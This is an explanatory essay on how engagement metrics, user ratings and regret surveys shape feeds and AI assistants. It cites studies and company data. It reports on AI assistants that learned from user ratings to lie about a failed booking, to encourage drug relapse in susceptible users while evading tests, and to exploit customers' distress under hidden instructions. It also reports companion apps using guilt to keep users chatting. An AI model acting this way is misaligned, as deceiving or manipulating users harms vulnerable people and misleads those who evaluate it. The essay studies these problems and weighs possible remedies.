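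The researchers started with Llama 3, which its developer had already trained for safety. Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the assistant on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated assistant, and repeated the process.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as relapse into drug use, and rewarded the assistant for encouraging them, which it learned to do.

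Real people seeking help would often reward honesty, so the researchers then made most of the simulated users reward it. Only 2% still rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The result held even when the researchers didn't describe anyone as gullible, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

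This behavior is hard to detect from averages. If the assistant harms every susceptible user and nobody else, the overall rate of harmful replies is 2%, and the rate on a test set without such users is zero. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

The attempted fixes worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the assistant replaced lying with a subtler way to avoid bad ratings. It learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

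The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful behavior, but not how many real users do, because the researchers decided in advance which simulated users would. Williams and colleagues argue, plausibly, that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users reward such behavior. Susceptible users were also easier to identify in the simulation because they revealed their susceptibility in the text, which real users may not do. OpenAI's GPT-4o update later provided real-world evidence that a reward based on user ratings can contribute to flattery, though OpenAI didn't report that the model targeted particular users.

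Later work has tested whether newer models will exploit vulnerable people when a company instructs them to promote a particular option. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a customer service assistant, sometimes with a hidden instruction to promote an option they would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen models followed the instruction, and 12 used a customer's disclosed distress or money problems to promote the option. Among the nine open models, the rate of this behavior was 10.4 percentage points higher for customers who said money was extremely tight than for those who said it was no issue.

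GPT-6.1-sol was the exception. It pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, which shows that a developer can largely prevent the behavior. The models got the goal from a prompt, not from training on feedback, so the study shows that many models can already exploit a person's vulnerability, but not that user ratings would teach them to do so.

User ratings might also fail to reveal the gap between engagement and what users value. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people took advice from versions of GPT-4o with or without a hidden objective. The hidden objective raised the odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

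### Goodbyes that come too early or too late

Meta's assistant trained on heart reactions said goodbye too readily, but companion apps have the opposite problem. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps, including Chai, Replika and Character.ai, responded to 1,200 farewells. In 37% of cases, the app used one of six tactics to keep the user in the conversation, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. One companion said it had taken a selfie and asked whether the user wanted to see it.

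The audit recorded the apps' real replies to simulated users. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. In the three collections of chats that De Freitas and colleagues checked, real people said goodbye to chatbots in 11% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones. Regular users might see these tactics more or less often than the audit suggests, because its conversations were so short.

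In experiments with 3,300 US adults, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That multiple may make the effect sound larger than it was, because people who get an ordinary goodbye have little reason to write more. Those who stayed after a manipulative farewell did so out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A message log would record an angry reply as continued use, just as Facebook's point system counted hostile comments.

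De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies have an incentive to design apps this way, but their audit can't show whether anyone did so deliberately. A scorer like Chai's could select such farewells without anyone asking for them. The tactics could also come from the fiction and role-play in a model's training data.

The two kinds of bad goodbye come from optimizing for different engagement metrics. Users tend to press hearts at the end of a conversation, so training on hearts favors endings, while optimizing for further messages favors delaying them. Facebook's engagement metrics similarly diverged when time spent fell while the decline in comments slowed.

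Conversation length and retention can also diverge, as they did at Chai. In the last experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to stop using the app, and needy or coercive language had the strongest effect. A company that optimizes for messages today might therefore keep a guilt-inducing farewell that a company optimizing for monthly retention would remove. To predict how an assistant will go wrong, an auditor needs to know exactly which reaction the company rewards, not just that it "optimizes for engagement."

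### Telling preference change from learning

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's preferences never change. She consumes too much, but on reflection she still knows what she wants. The problem is harder if an assistant changes what she wants, because she may then sincerely approve of the result.

Williams and colleagues cite earlier work by their co-author Micah Carroll and others showing that recommender systems can have an incentive to influence people to get better feedback. A system can raise its score by finding what a user likes or by making her like what it can easily supply. They also report Carroll's view that the proposed solutions may all depend on unrealistic assumptions.

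A change in preferences isn't bad in itself. YouTube describes recommending jazz to a tennis fan because other tennis fans enjoyed it. If she comes to love jazz, most people would say she discovered something. Now suppose the woman with the bakery plan is much keener on it after six weeks of using an assistant. She may have learned that rents are lower than she feared, or the assistant may have stopped mentioning how often bakeries fail. Her hearts, messages and return visits could be the same in both cases.

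Random assignment can establish that an assistant caused a change in its users. YouTube has defended its recommendations by citing research concluding that people's viewing of political videos mostly reflects their existing preferences. An experiment could separate those preferences from the system's influence, but it would not show whether any influence came from users learning something.

To study beliefs, researchers could assign people with business plans to an encouraging assistant or a plain one, then add a step after six weeks in which everyone gets the same complete set of facts. If the encouraged group had learned something the plain group hadn't, the plain group should become more enthusiastic. If the encouragement had worked by leaving things out, the encouraged group should become less enthusiastic. Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the second pattern, since sycophantic replies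 were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

When a person's taste changes, facts can't settle which preference is right. The tennis fan is now glad of the jazz, though she might earlier have preferred to spend her evenings on tennis, and neither preference is a mistake. Jiang and colleagues report that Carroll and colleagues define manipulation by its process, as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency. By that definition, hiding the tennis videos to make jazz look better is manipulative even if she ends up just as happy as she would if jazz were recommended openly, which is not manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) applies a similar distinction in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from what people then believe and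 do.

People can judge how an assistant influences them only if they know how it chooses its replies. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic assistant as objective, fair or honest. They would probably have endorsed its influence if asked, because they didn't know that the researchers had told it to agree with them. A better test would be to tell people how the assistant chose its replies and then ask whether they still accept the advice. An assistant's developer could run that test on its own users, but outsiders usually can't because they don't know which reactions shaped the replies.

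## Asking users what they regret

People often know more about a conversation's value a month later than when it ended. Suppose an assistant can give the woman with the bakery plan one of two replies. Reply A praises the plan, and 30% of users in her position press thumbs-up. Reply B goes through the rents and failure rates, and 22% press thumbs-up. A month later, 12% of those who got reply A regret relying on it, compared with 3% for reply B.

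Regret here means a user's later judgment that an interaction was not worth it or led her wrong. Engineers who build recommender systems also use the word for a different quantity. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among options and observes only the reward of the option it chose. Its regret after $T$ rounds is the reward it lost by not always choosing the best option:

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}$$

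Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the option chosen in round $t$. If the reward is a thumbs-up, giving reply B 100 times adds 8 to this total. A system that always gives reply A has zero bandit regret, even though 12 in 100 users wish they had not listened to it.

### How a feed learns from a survey

Feeds have used surveys for years, mostly to measure satisfaction. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one in Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Each day, Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks users how well the last video matched their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights the thousands of answers to correct for who responded, reduces each to yes or no, and trains a small model to predict that answer. The model's estimate for each user and video becomes one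 more term in the ranking score.

The small model takes the main ranker's predictions of likes, watch time and other reactions as inputs, and learns which reactions tend to go with a yes. This gives the company some evidence of how much weight each reaction should get, though the company still has to decide how much a predicted yes should count.

Meta's model predicted survey ratings correctly 71.5% of the time, up from 59.5% for the rule it replaced. In an A/B test with over ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because Meta had trained the model to predict them. A harder test would have been to ask people at the end of the week whether they were glad they had spent the time.

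Surveys of this kind were already common in February 2024, when *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reported on a workshop of practitioners and academics. Five of the seven platforms represented there used them. The paper's account of industry practice is now dated, but its account of the difficulties is still useful. One platform's predictions of people's answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with the answers they gave, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. People also answered differently when asked whether a post made them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry.

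Because answers depend on wording, a company can choose a question for the answers it produces. Cunningham and colleagues relay a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. That may have been sensible, but a survey designed this way can reflect the company's goals as well as its users' opinions.

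### A question that predicts return visits

Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but the participants knew of no clear public evidence. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 Meta paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, has since reported a field result for short-term retention. The researchers asked each surveyed user of a video feed in 18 countries one of three questions, and collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question. They then tested whether the answers helped predict who would return the next day better than recorded behavior alone.

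| Survey answer added to the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |

As expected, asking people whether they will return helps predict whether they do. Knowing whether someone found a video worthwhile (second row) didn't help predict her return, which weakens the case for treating return visits as a sign of value. Meta drew a different lesson and built the last question into the ranking. If a company keeps whichever question best predicts retention, its survey will end up measuring retention.

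Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict the probability $\hat p$ that a user would call herself likely to return, and changed each video's score as follows:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[\hat p > 0.76] - \beta\,\mathbf{1}[\hat p < 0.38]\,(0.38 - \hat p)$$

A video with $\hat p = 0.8$ gains a fixed amount $\alpha$, one with $\hat p = 0.5$ keeps its score, and one with $\hat p = 0.18$ loses $0.2\beta$, where the company sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, while "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.4%. Users may well have been better off, since they complained less.

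Neither a next-day prediction nor a 14-day test can detect slow effects. In an older Facebook experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the company removed many of the quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait, from some users' ranking. Those users were more active than everyone else after a month but less active after two years.

### What people say about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) tested whether ranking by engagement gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read them all in random order and said whether they wanted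 to see tweets like each one.

Users preferred the ranked tweets to the newest ones by only 0.06 standard deviations. If ratings followed a normal distribution, a ranked tweet would be rated above one of the newest tweets about 52% of the time. Among political tweets, users preferred the newest ones by 0.18 standard deviations, so a ranked tweet would be rated higher only about 45% of the time. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, even though users said they barely preferred the tweets it selected.

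The researchers also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed that ranked by stated preferences might therefore show people fewer opposing views. The evidence is limited because the researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them selected by Twitter's ranking.

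Minutes after people had read something, Milli and colleagues asked them whether they wanted to see it. For *YouTube Regrets*, Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, offered a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 volunteers sent 3,362 reports, 71% of which concerned videos that YouTube had recommended.

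The 71% figure overstates the case against the recommendations because people watch many recommended videos. Better evidence is Mozilla's finding that recommended videos were 40% more likely to be reported than videos people had searched for. At that rate, if all the other reports had come from searches, recommended videos would have made up about 64% of viewing, so most of the 71% would reflect how often people watched them.

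The volunteers had chosen to install a tool for reporting regrets, and only 4% of the 37,380 who installed it sent a report. We therefore can't use the rate of 11 to 17.5 reports per 10,000 videos to estimate how much regret ordinary viewers feel. People who distrusted YouTube were probably more likely to join, which would raise the rate, but most viewers don't bother to report a video that merely wasted ten minutes, so some regret goes uncounted.

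In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked people about nearly all their phone use, whether or not they had a complaint. For a week, software on the phones of 17 Android users took a screenshot every five seconds. At the end of each day, participants reviewed their sessions and rated their regret for each one on a seven-point scale. A language model sorted 34,313 screenshots from social media apps by activity.

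Participants most regretted viewing recommended content and comments. When they opened an app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, which slightly increased regret. *Reflect, not Regret* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2021) had reported a similar pattern, in which suggested posts next to a search box sidetracked people and very short videos led them to watch "just a bit more". Seventeen participants are too few to estimate how common these regrets are among the public, and people who are already bored or tired may both scroll more and regret more. But both studies connect regret to particular features, which a company could change and test.

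### Thumbs-up and regret in conversations with Claude

Evidence about assistants is newer and less direct. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, to moral judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions at odds with their values.

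Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already occurred. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in another 0.018%, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to the chat to say that they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me."

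To see how users rated such exchanges, the researchers classified another 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had already acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. Most users who had adopted a false belief never expressed regret.

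These results support the worry that users can approve of a conversation at first and regret it later, but they don't show the same people changing their minds. The researchers could see regret only if the user voiced it in the same conversation, and each rating applied to the whole conversation. This method partly accounts for the low ratings, since someone who has just complained about a ruined relationship is unlikely to press thumbs-up. A direct test would ask people who pressed thumbs-up to rate the conversation again a month later.

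The study also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers sampled 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite risky answers, then used best-of-N to select the replies the reward model scored highest. Selection didn't change the share of risky replies much. The reward model therefore favored risky replies less than the users' ratings would suggest, but using it didn't correct the problem.

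### Rating a reply after seeing its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to collect later judgments without waiting for them, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A user who rates advice immediately has to predict how things will turn out, and the advice affects her prediction. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by making her too optimistic.

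In this method, a simulated user reads the assistant's advice and decides what to do. A second model predicts what would happen next, and a rater sees that outcome before judging the advice. The simulated outcome may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on how attractive the assistant made the choice sound, so exaggeration no longer improves the rating.

The researchers trained small Llama models as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing both the customers and the raters. Customers wanted a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the assistant to find out which products had it. When training rewarded immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while customers' purchases got worse. One assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the version trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions did.

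They then recruited 200 people to use two of the trained assistants in ten shopping scenarios. Participants chatted, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
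| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returns) | 64% | 23% |

A value of −1 means the product bought failed the requirement, 0 means no purchase, and 1 means the product bought was the cheapest suitable one. The two assistants' first ratings were about equal, so a company that relied on those ratings might have released the assistant whose advice people regretted almost three times as often.

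This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating can matter, but the setting favored hindsight. Each participant had one clear requirement and learned within minutes whether it was met. Simulating whether a bakery will succeed is less reliable than checking for 8K resolution. If the simulator predicted that most bakeries thrive, raters would see good outcomes and reward encouragement. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

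People who bought nothing also got no new information, so someone whom the assistant had wrongly talked out of a suitable television had no way to learn what she had missed. According to research that Guo and colleagues summarize, regret about things people did tends to be stronger in the short term, while regret about things they failed to do tends to be stronger in the long term. An assistant trained on early regret could therefore learn to discourage people from doing anything they might soon regret, including opening a bakery that would have succeeded.

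### Adding regret to the score

A company can combine immediate approval and later regret in one score:

$$S = P(\text{thumbs-up}) - \lambda\,P(\text{regret})$$

For the two replies about the bakery, this gives $0.30 - 0.12\lambda$ for reply A and $0.22 - 0.03\lambda$ for reply B. Reply B wins if

$$0.09\,\lambda > 0.08, \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda > 0.89$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, reply A still wins by 0.24 to 0.205. At $\lambda = 2$, reply B wins by 0.16 to 0.06.

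At a weight of 0.89, one regretted decision cancels slightly less than one thumbs-up. Few people would treat the two as nearly equal if the decision was to quit a job, so almost any sensible weight favors reply B. But that conclusion depends on knowing the true rates of regret, which several common errors would hide.

| Error in the survey | Measured regret, A | Measured regret, B | B wins if the weight exceeds |
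|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 3% | 0.89 |
| People with regrets are a quarter as likely to answer | 3.3% | 0.8% | 3.2 |
| Another 8% of B's users blame it for honest bad news | 12% | 11% | 8 |
| Three-quarters of A's regrets never surface because the error goes unnoticed | 3% | 3% | No weight is enough |

The second row assumes that 20% of satisfied users answer the survey but only 5% of users with regrets do, perhaps because many of those with regrets have stopped using the assistant. At a weight of 1, reply B should win narrowly, but the survey would make reply A win by a wide margin.

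Bakhshi and colleagues corrected their survey for such differences by estimating how likely each kind of user was to respond and giving more weight to the kinds who rarely did. If young people answer half as often as older people, each young person's answer counts double. This works for characteristics the company has recorded, such as age, country and past activity, but it fails if two users look the same in the records and one of them doesn't answer because she regrets the advice. The company could instead pick a small random group of people who didn't answer, pay them to respond, and use their answers to estimate the bias.

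Low response rates are a problem even if the answers are unbiased. By the same rule of thumb as for A/B tests, a company needs about 140 answers about each reply to tell a 12% regret rate from a 3% rate, and about 16,000 answers per version to tell 12% from 11%. If 2% of people respond, the company has to ask more than 800,000 users of each version to get 16,000 answers. It can train a model to predict the missing answers, as Meta does for Reels, but the model will share any bias in the answers it learned from.

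### Bad news, hidden errors and shaped judgments

The third row of the table concerns people who dislike what they heard. Someone who reads reply B and keeps her job may wonder about the bakery for years and say she regrets the conversation, even though the advice was sound. A careless reply can also lead to a good result by luck, and then nobody complains. Guo and colleagues describe a distinction between regret about an outcome and regret about how one reached a decision, which suggests asking about them separately. A company could first ask whether the assistant got the facts right and whether it left out anything important, then ask whether the user is happy with how things went. It could also have experts review a sample of the complaints using only what the assistant could have known at the time.

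Neither remedy helps with errors that users never discover. A user who gets a wrong date for a historical event may never learn that it's wrong, and so never regret the reply. People in Anthropic's study who had adopted false beliefs kept giving good ratings, so waiting longer before asking them might not help. For factual claims, a company learns more by checking a random sample of replies than by surveying the people who believed them.

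The company can also ask too early. The bakery owner may be delighted with reply A after a month, while she is still choosing ovens, but go bankrupt by month 18. Her answer at that point would come too late to decide a release, as three-month retention does, but the company could use it to check whether its quick surveys predict outcomes that take longer to appear.

An assistant can also change users' judgment before a survey measures it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment that assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, or to a group without one. The gap between people's willingness to seek advice from an AI and from friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. Feeling understood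 accounted statistically for 59% of the effect.

This shift is modest, but it affects how someone finds out that advice was bad. If the bakery owner stops discussing her plan with a skeptical sister, she loses someone who might have pointed out the mistake. She may then report no regret because the assistant has become her main source of opinions about its own advice. As with the preference changes discussed earlier, her approval is weak evidence unless she first sees any facts the assistant left out.

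These weaknesses matter more once a company trains on the answers. An assistant rewarded for low regret could learn to hedge every recommendation, advise against every risk, or persuade people that a bad result was their own fault. Using regret as a guardrail metric is safer, because the model is never rewarded for lowering it.

### Which uses suit a delayed question

Delayed questions work best when the outcome arrives soon, the user can see it, and one piece of advice strongly influenced it. The RLHS experiment suggests that shopping fits these conditions well. The timings below are examples of when a company might ask.

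| Use of the assistant | When to ask | A suitable question |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | After the return period | Did it have the features you asked for? |
| Planning a trip | A few days after the return | Did the bookings and opening times turn out to be right? |
| Repairing an appliance | One week | Does it still work? |
| Drafting a difficult message | Two days, then one month | Are you glad you sent it in those words? |
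| Preparing for a job interview | After the interview | Which advice would you ignore next time? |

Most of these questions are about something specific, so the answers depend less on mood than a general rating of regret would. For code, a company usually learns more by running the program than by surveying the programmer, though she may discover months later that the code is hard to maintain.

Decisions about careers, health and relationships are harder to assess, because the results take longer and have many causes. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice in all three areas. A survey could record whether someone followed the advice, but not whether it helped, because she can't tell how her life would have gone with other advice. To learn that, researchers would have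 to assign people at random to different versions of the assistant and compare how they fared. Sharma and colleagues note that two randomized trials of sustained use, including the one by Luettgau and colleagues, found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

A survey is a poor safeguard for someone in a crisis. She needs a safe reply immediately, and a survey weeks later could reopen a painful subject. Even in ordinary cases, a survey notification may bring a user back to the app. A company that wants to measure regret without increasing use can send the survey and collect answers by email, and exclude any visits the survey causes from its retention figures.

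## Where the comparison between feeds and assistants fails

If someone uses an assistant to fix her dishwasher, the company can later ask her whether it still works. Few people open a feed with a task like that. Such tasks let developers judge an assistant by more than engagement, but other differences make engagement optimization more powerful in an assistant than in a feed.

### Composing for one reader

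A feed such as X can rank only what people have posted. A viewer might respond most strongly to a post that praises her bakery plan and mentions her street and recipes, but nobody has written that post. An assistant can write it in seconds. The supply of posts therefore limits how far a feed can be optimized, but this limit doesn't apply to an assistant once training changes what it writes.

In the opinion piece *Three Lessons from the Social Media Era for the Age of AI*, Gürsun points out that a feed offers many competing voices, while an assistant offers a single voice that synthesizes them. Other readers can answer a false post on X, but usually only the user sees an assistant's reply, so she has to notice any false claims herself.

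Many users don't seem to check an assistant's answers, at least within the chat. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzes 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by an opt-in US panel between July 2025 and June 2026. Only 19% of political conversations contained any reaction to an answer. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of them and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. When they disputed an answer, they mostly asserted a view they already held. Some probably checked elsewhere without mentioning it. Still, a company that trained on these reactions would learn more about what users believe than about whether the answers were true.

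Problems are also easier to fix in an assistant because it composes the text itself. X can't stop people from writing posts that provoke replies, so it has to keep changing its ranking as they adapt. OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's teasers with a model update, and no outside writers were trying to bring them back.

### A reward that affects every topic

Changing a feed's weights reorders posts, and a company can limit the change to certain subjects, as Facebook did for civic and health posts. The effects of training an assistant on a reward are harder to confine because the same model answers every prompt. When Meta trained its assistant on users' heart reactions, many of them given in role-play and casual chat, even its replies to gibberish changed.

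Engagement optimization has a stronger effect in assistants than in feeds because habits learned in one kind of conversation can carry over to others. A habit that a model learns from people who want company can appear in an answer about lab results. Good habits can spread the same way, so a company that rewards accuracy where it can check answers may also get somewhat more accurate answers where it can't. How much carries over has to be measured for each model.

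### What people ask for

People usually tell an assistant what they want, whereas a feed such as X has to infer it. Typing a request also takes more thought than watching the next video, so the request is probably closer to what the person would want on reflection. This weakens the case for optimizing for engagement, because developers can judge the reply against the request. Requests are still an imperfect guide, since some people ask for reassurance when they need criticism.

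Software can check the results of some requests without human judgment. OpenAI's usage data, published in October 2026, gives an idea of how common such requests are. An automated classifier sorted a million requests a month from adults on ChatGPT's individual plans. The table combines figures from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) and *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026). The last column is a rough judgment and not part of OpenAI's data.

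| Topic | Share of requests, September 2026 | Can software check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health | 28.1% | Seldom |
| Writing | 21.4% | Length and format, but not whether it is good |
| Seeking information | About 20% | Often, if reliable sources exist |
| Images and other media | 8.8% | Partly |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 4.6% | Usually |

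The category with the most easily checked results is the smallest in the table, and its share has fallen from 13.5% in July 2024. But OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so part of the decline may come from programmers moving to other products. Checkable results protect users much less in the consumer app than in those products.

Much of the consumer app's use is personal. In the Rutgers data, health and medicine was the most common of 28 main subjects, at 10.2% of conversations. A broader count, which included emotional support, put health at 22%. Emotional support made up a fifth of that, or about 4% of all conversations. That share is small, but the total number of conversations is very large, and emotional support is the kind of use where it is hardest to tell whether a response that users approve of also benefits them.

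### When less use is a success

An assistant can shorten a session by finishing the task. If ChatGPT fixes a spreadsheet formula on the first try, the user leaves, while a bad answer might keep her there for ten more messages. Session length is therefore an even worse measure of value for an assistant than for a feed that people open for entertainment. This gives developers a reason to ignore session length, but it doesn't give them a reason to ignore return visits.

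In August 2025, OpenAI accepted this argument and began showing break reminders during long sessions. The table compares OpenAI's public aims with what the company has reported or journalists have documented.

| Stated aim | Documented practice |
|---|---|
| Time spent and clicks matter less than whether users did what they came for (August 2025) | An internal target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 |
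| Less time in the product is often a sign of success (August 2025) | A public report in June 2026 that presents more messages per day as deeper use |
| No optimizing for time spent in ChatGPT (January 2026) | Return visits watched daily, weekly and monthly |
| User trust before user value, advertiser value and revenue, in that order (2026) | Advertising plans paused in December 2025 to improve the product |

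The missed user target comes from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The order of priorities comes from Communicate, a trade publication that attributes it to the leaders of OpenAI's advertising business.

None of these practices breaks OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent, which a company can keep while pursuing daily users. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, makes this point in a satirical translation of the pledge, which is a prediction rather than evidence: "We will optimize for retention, then conversion, then revenue per user." In an essay carried by DT Next, a researcher who quit OpenAI cites reports that the company already optimizes for daily active users, and suggests that it probably does so by making the model more flattering. OpenAI's April 2025 update is consistent with this, but the public record doesn't show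 that anyone chose flattery as a method.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) shows how easily a company can slip back into counting use as benefit. It reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages per day than when they joined and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI presents these figures as a picture of how AI benefits humanity. The growing range of tasks somewhat supports this, but OpenAI counts every kind of task a user has ever tried, so that number can never fall. The number of messages would also rise if replies got worse and people had to ask again.

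The pause in advertising is ambiguous too. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that Sam Altman wanted better speed, reliability and personalization, and that Nick Turley's team was focused on growing ChatGPT and making it feel "more intuitive and personal". A company would do this whether it put users first or wanted a larger audience before selling ads.

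### What each source of income rewards

Each reply from an assistant uses noticeable computing power. Feeds have computing costs too, but ads usually cover them. An assistant's subscriber pays the same fee however many messages she sends, so each extra message reduces the company's profit.

The computing cost of each reply is a weaker deterrent to maximizing use than it seems. Suppose a reply costs half a cent and a subscription costs $20 a month. A subscriber who sends ten messages a day costs the company $1.50 a month. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts ten months and brings in $185 after computing costs. If subscribers double their messages and nothing else changes, that figure falls to $170. But if the extra use becomes a habit that lowers the cancellation rate to 9%, it rises to about $189. The company profits from anything that makes people renew,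 including dependence, even though longer chats don't raise profits by themselves.

| Source of income | Direct effect of one more message | What the company has reason to increase |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | A loss of half a cent | Renewals |
| Advertising | A profit if ads bring in more than half a cent per message | Messages in places where ads appear |
| Usage-based pricing | A profit if the price exceeds the cost | Computation that customers will pay for |
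| Business contract with a fixed fee | A loss of half a cent | Results that persuade a manager to renew |

Business customers are now the most important of these for OpenAI. The company took in more than $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), and its business revenue doubled from the previous quarter. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that most revenue now came from sales to businesses, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026), which cites Reuters. A manager who pays for an assistant can compare the bill with the work it produces, and cares little whether employees enjoy the conversation. This weakens the incentive to optimize for engagement, although a manager may also take employee activity as a sign that the purchase was worthwhile.

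Advertising is a small but fast-growing part of OpenAI's revenue. In late August, about 200 days after ads began, OpenAI announced that they were bringing in over $1 billion a year at their current rate (东方财富网, *OpenAI广告业务上线约200天 年化营收规模突破10亿美元*, 2026). By early December the rate had reached $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The $2 billion rate is about 4% of OpenAI's total annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, whereas Meta earns nearly all its revenue from ads.

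The worry is that small increases in use could become very profitable. Meta reported 8% more engagement and 22% more advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026). These figures don't show that the added engagement caused the added revenue, because ad revenue also depends on what advertisers pay for each ad. The column makes a stronger argument that OpenAI's pledge about time spent would be hard for outsiders to measure.

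*ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of requests on the Free plan and 57.6% on the Go plan, the two plans with ads, had nothing to do with work. OpenAI therefore has the strongest financial reason to increase messages where requests are most personal and software can check the fewest results. If OpenAI trained a shared model on those users' reactions, the effects would also reach paying customers who never see an ad.

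### Agents that work unobserved

A feed gets a reaction, or at least a measurable pause, every few seconds, while an agent may work for hours before anyone looks at what it has done. OpenAI gave booking a doctor's appointment and planning a birthday party as examples of work that ChatGPT could do while the user was elsewhere. For tasks like these, time in the app is almost useless as a measure of success, so the developer has to measure the result, such as whether the appointment was booked.

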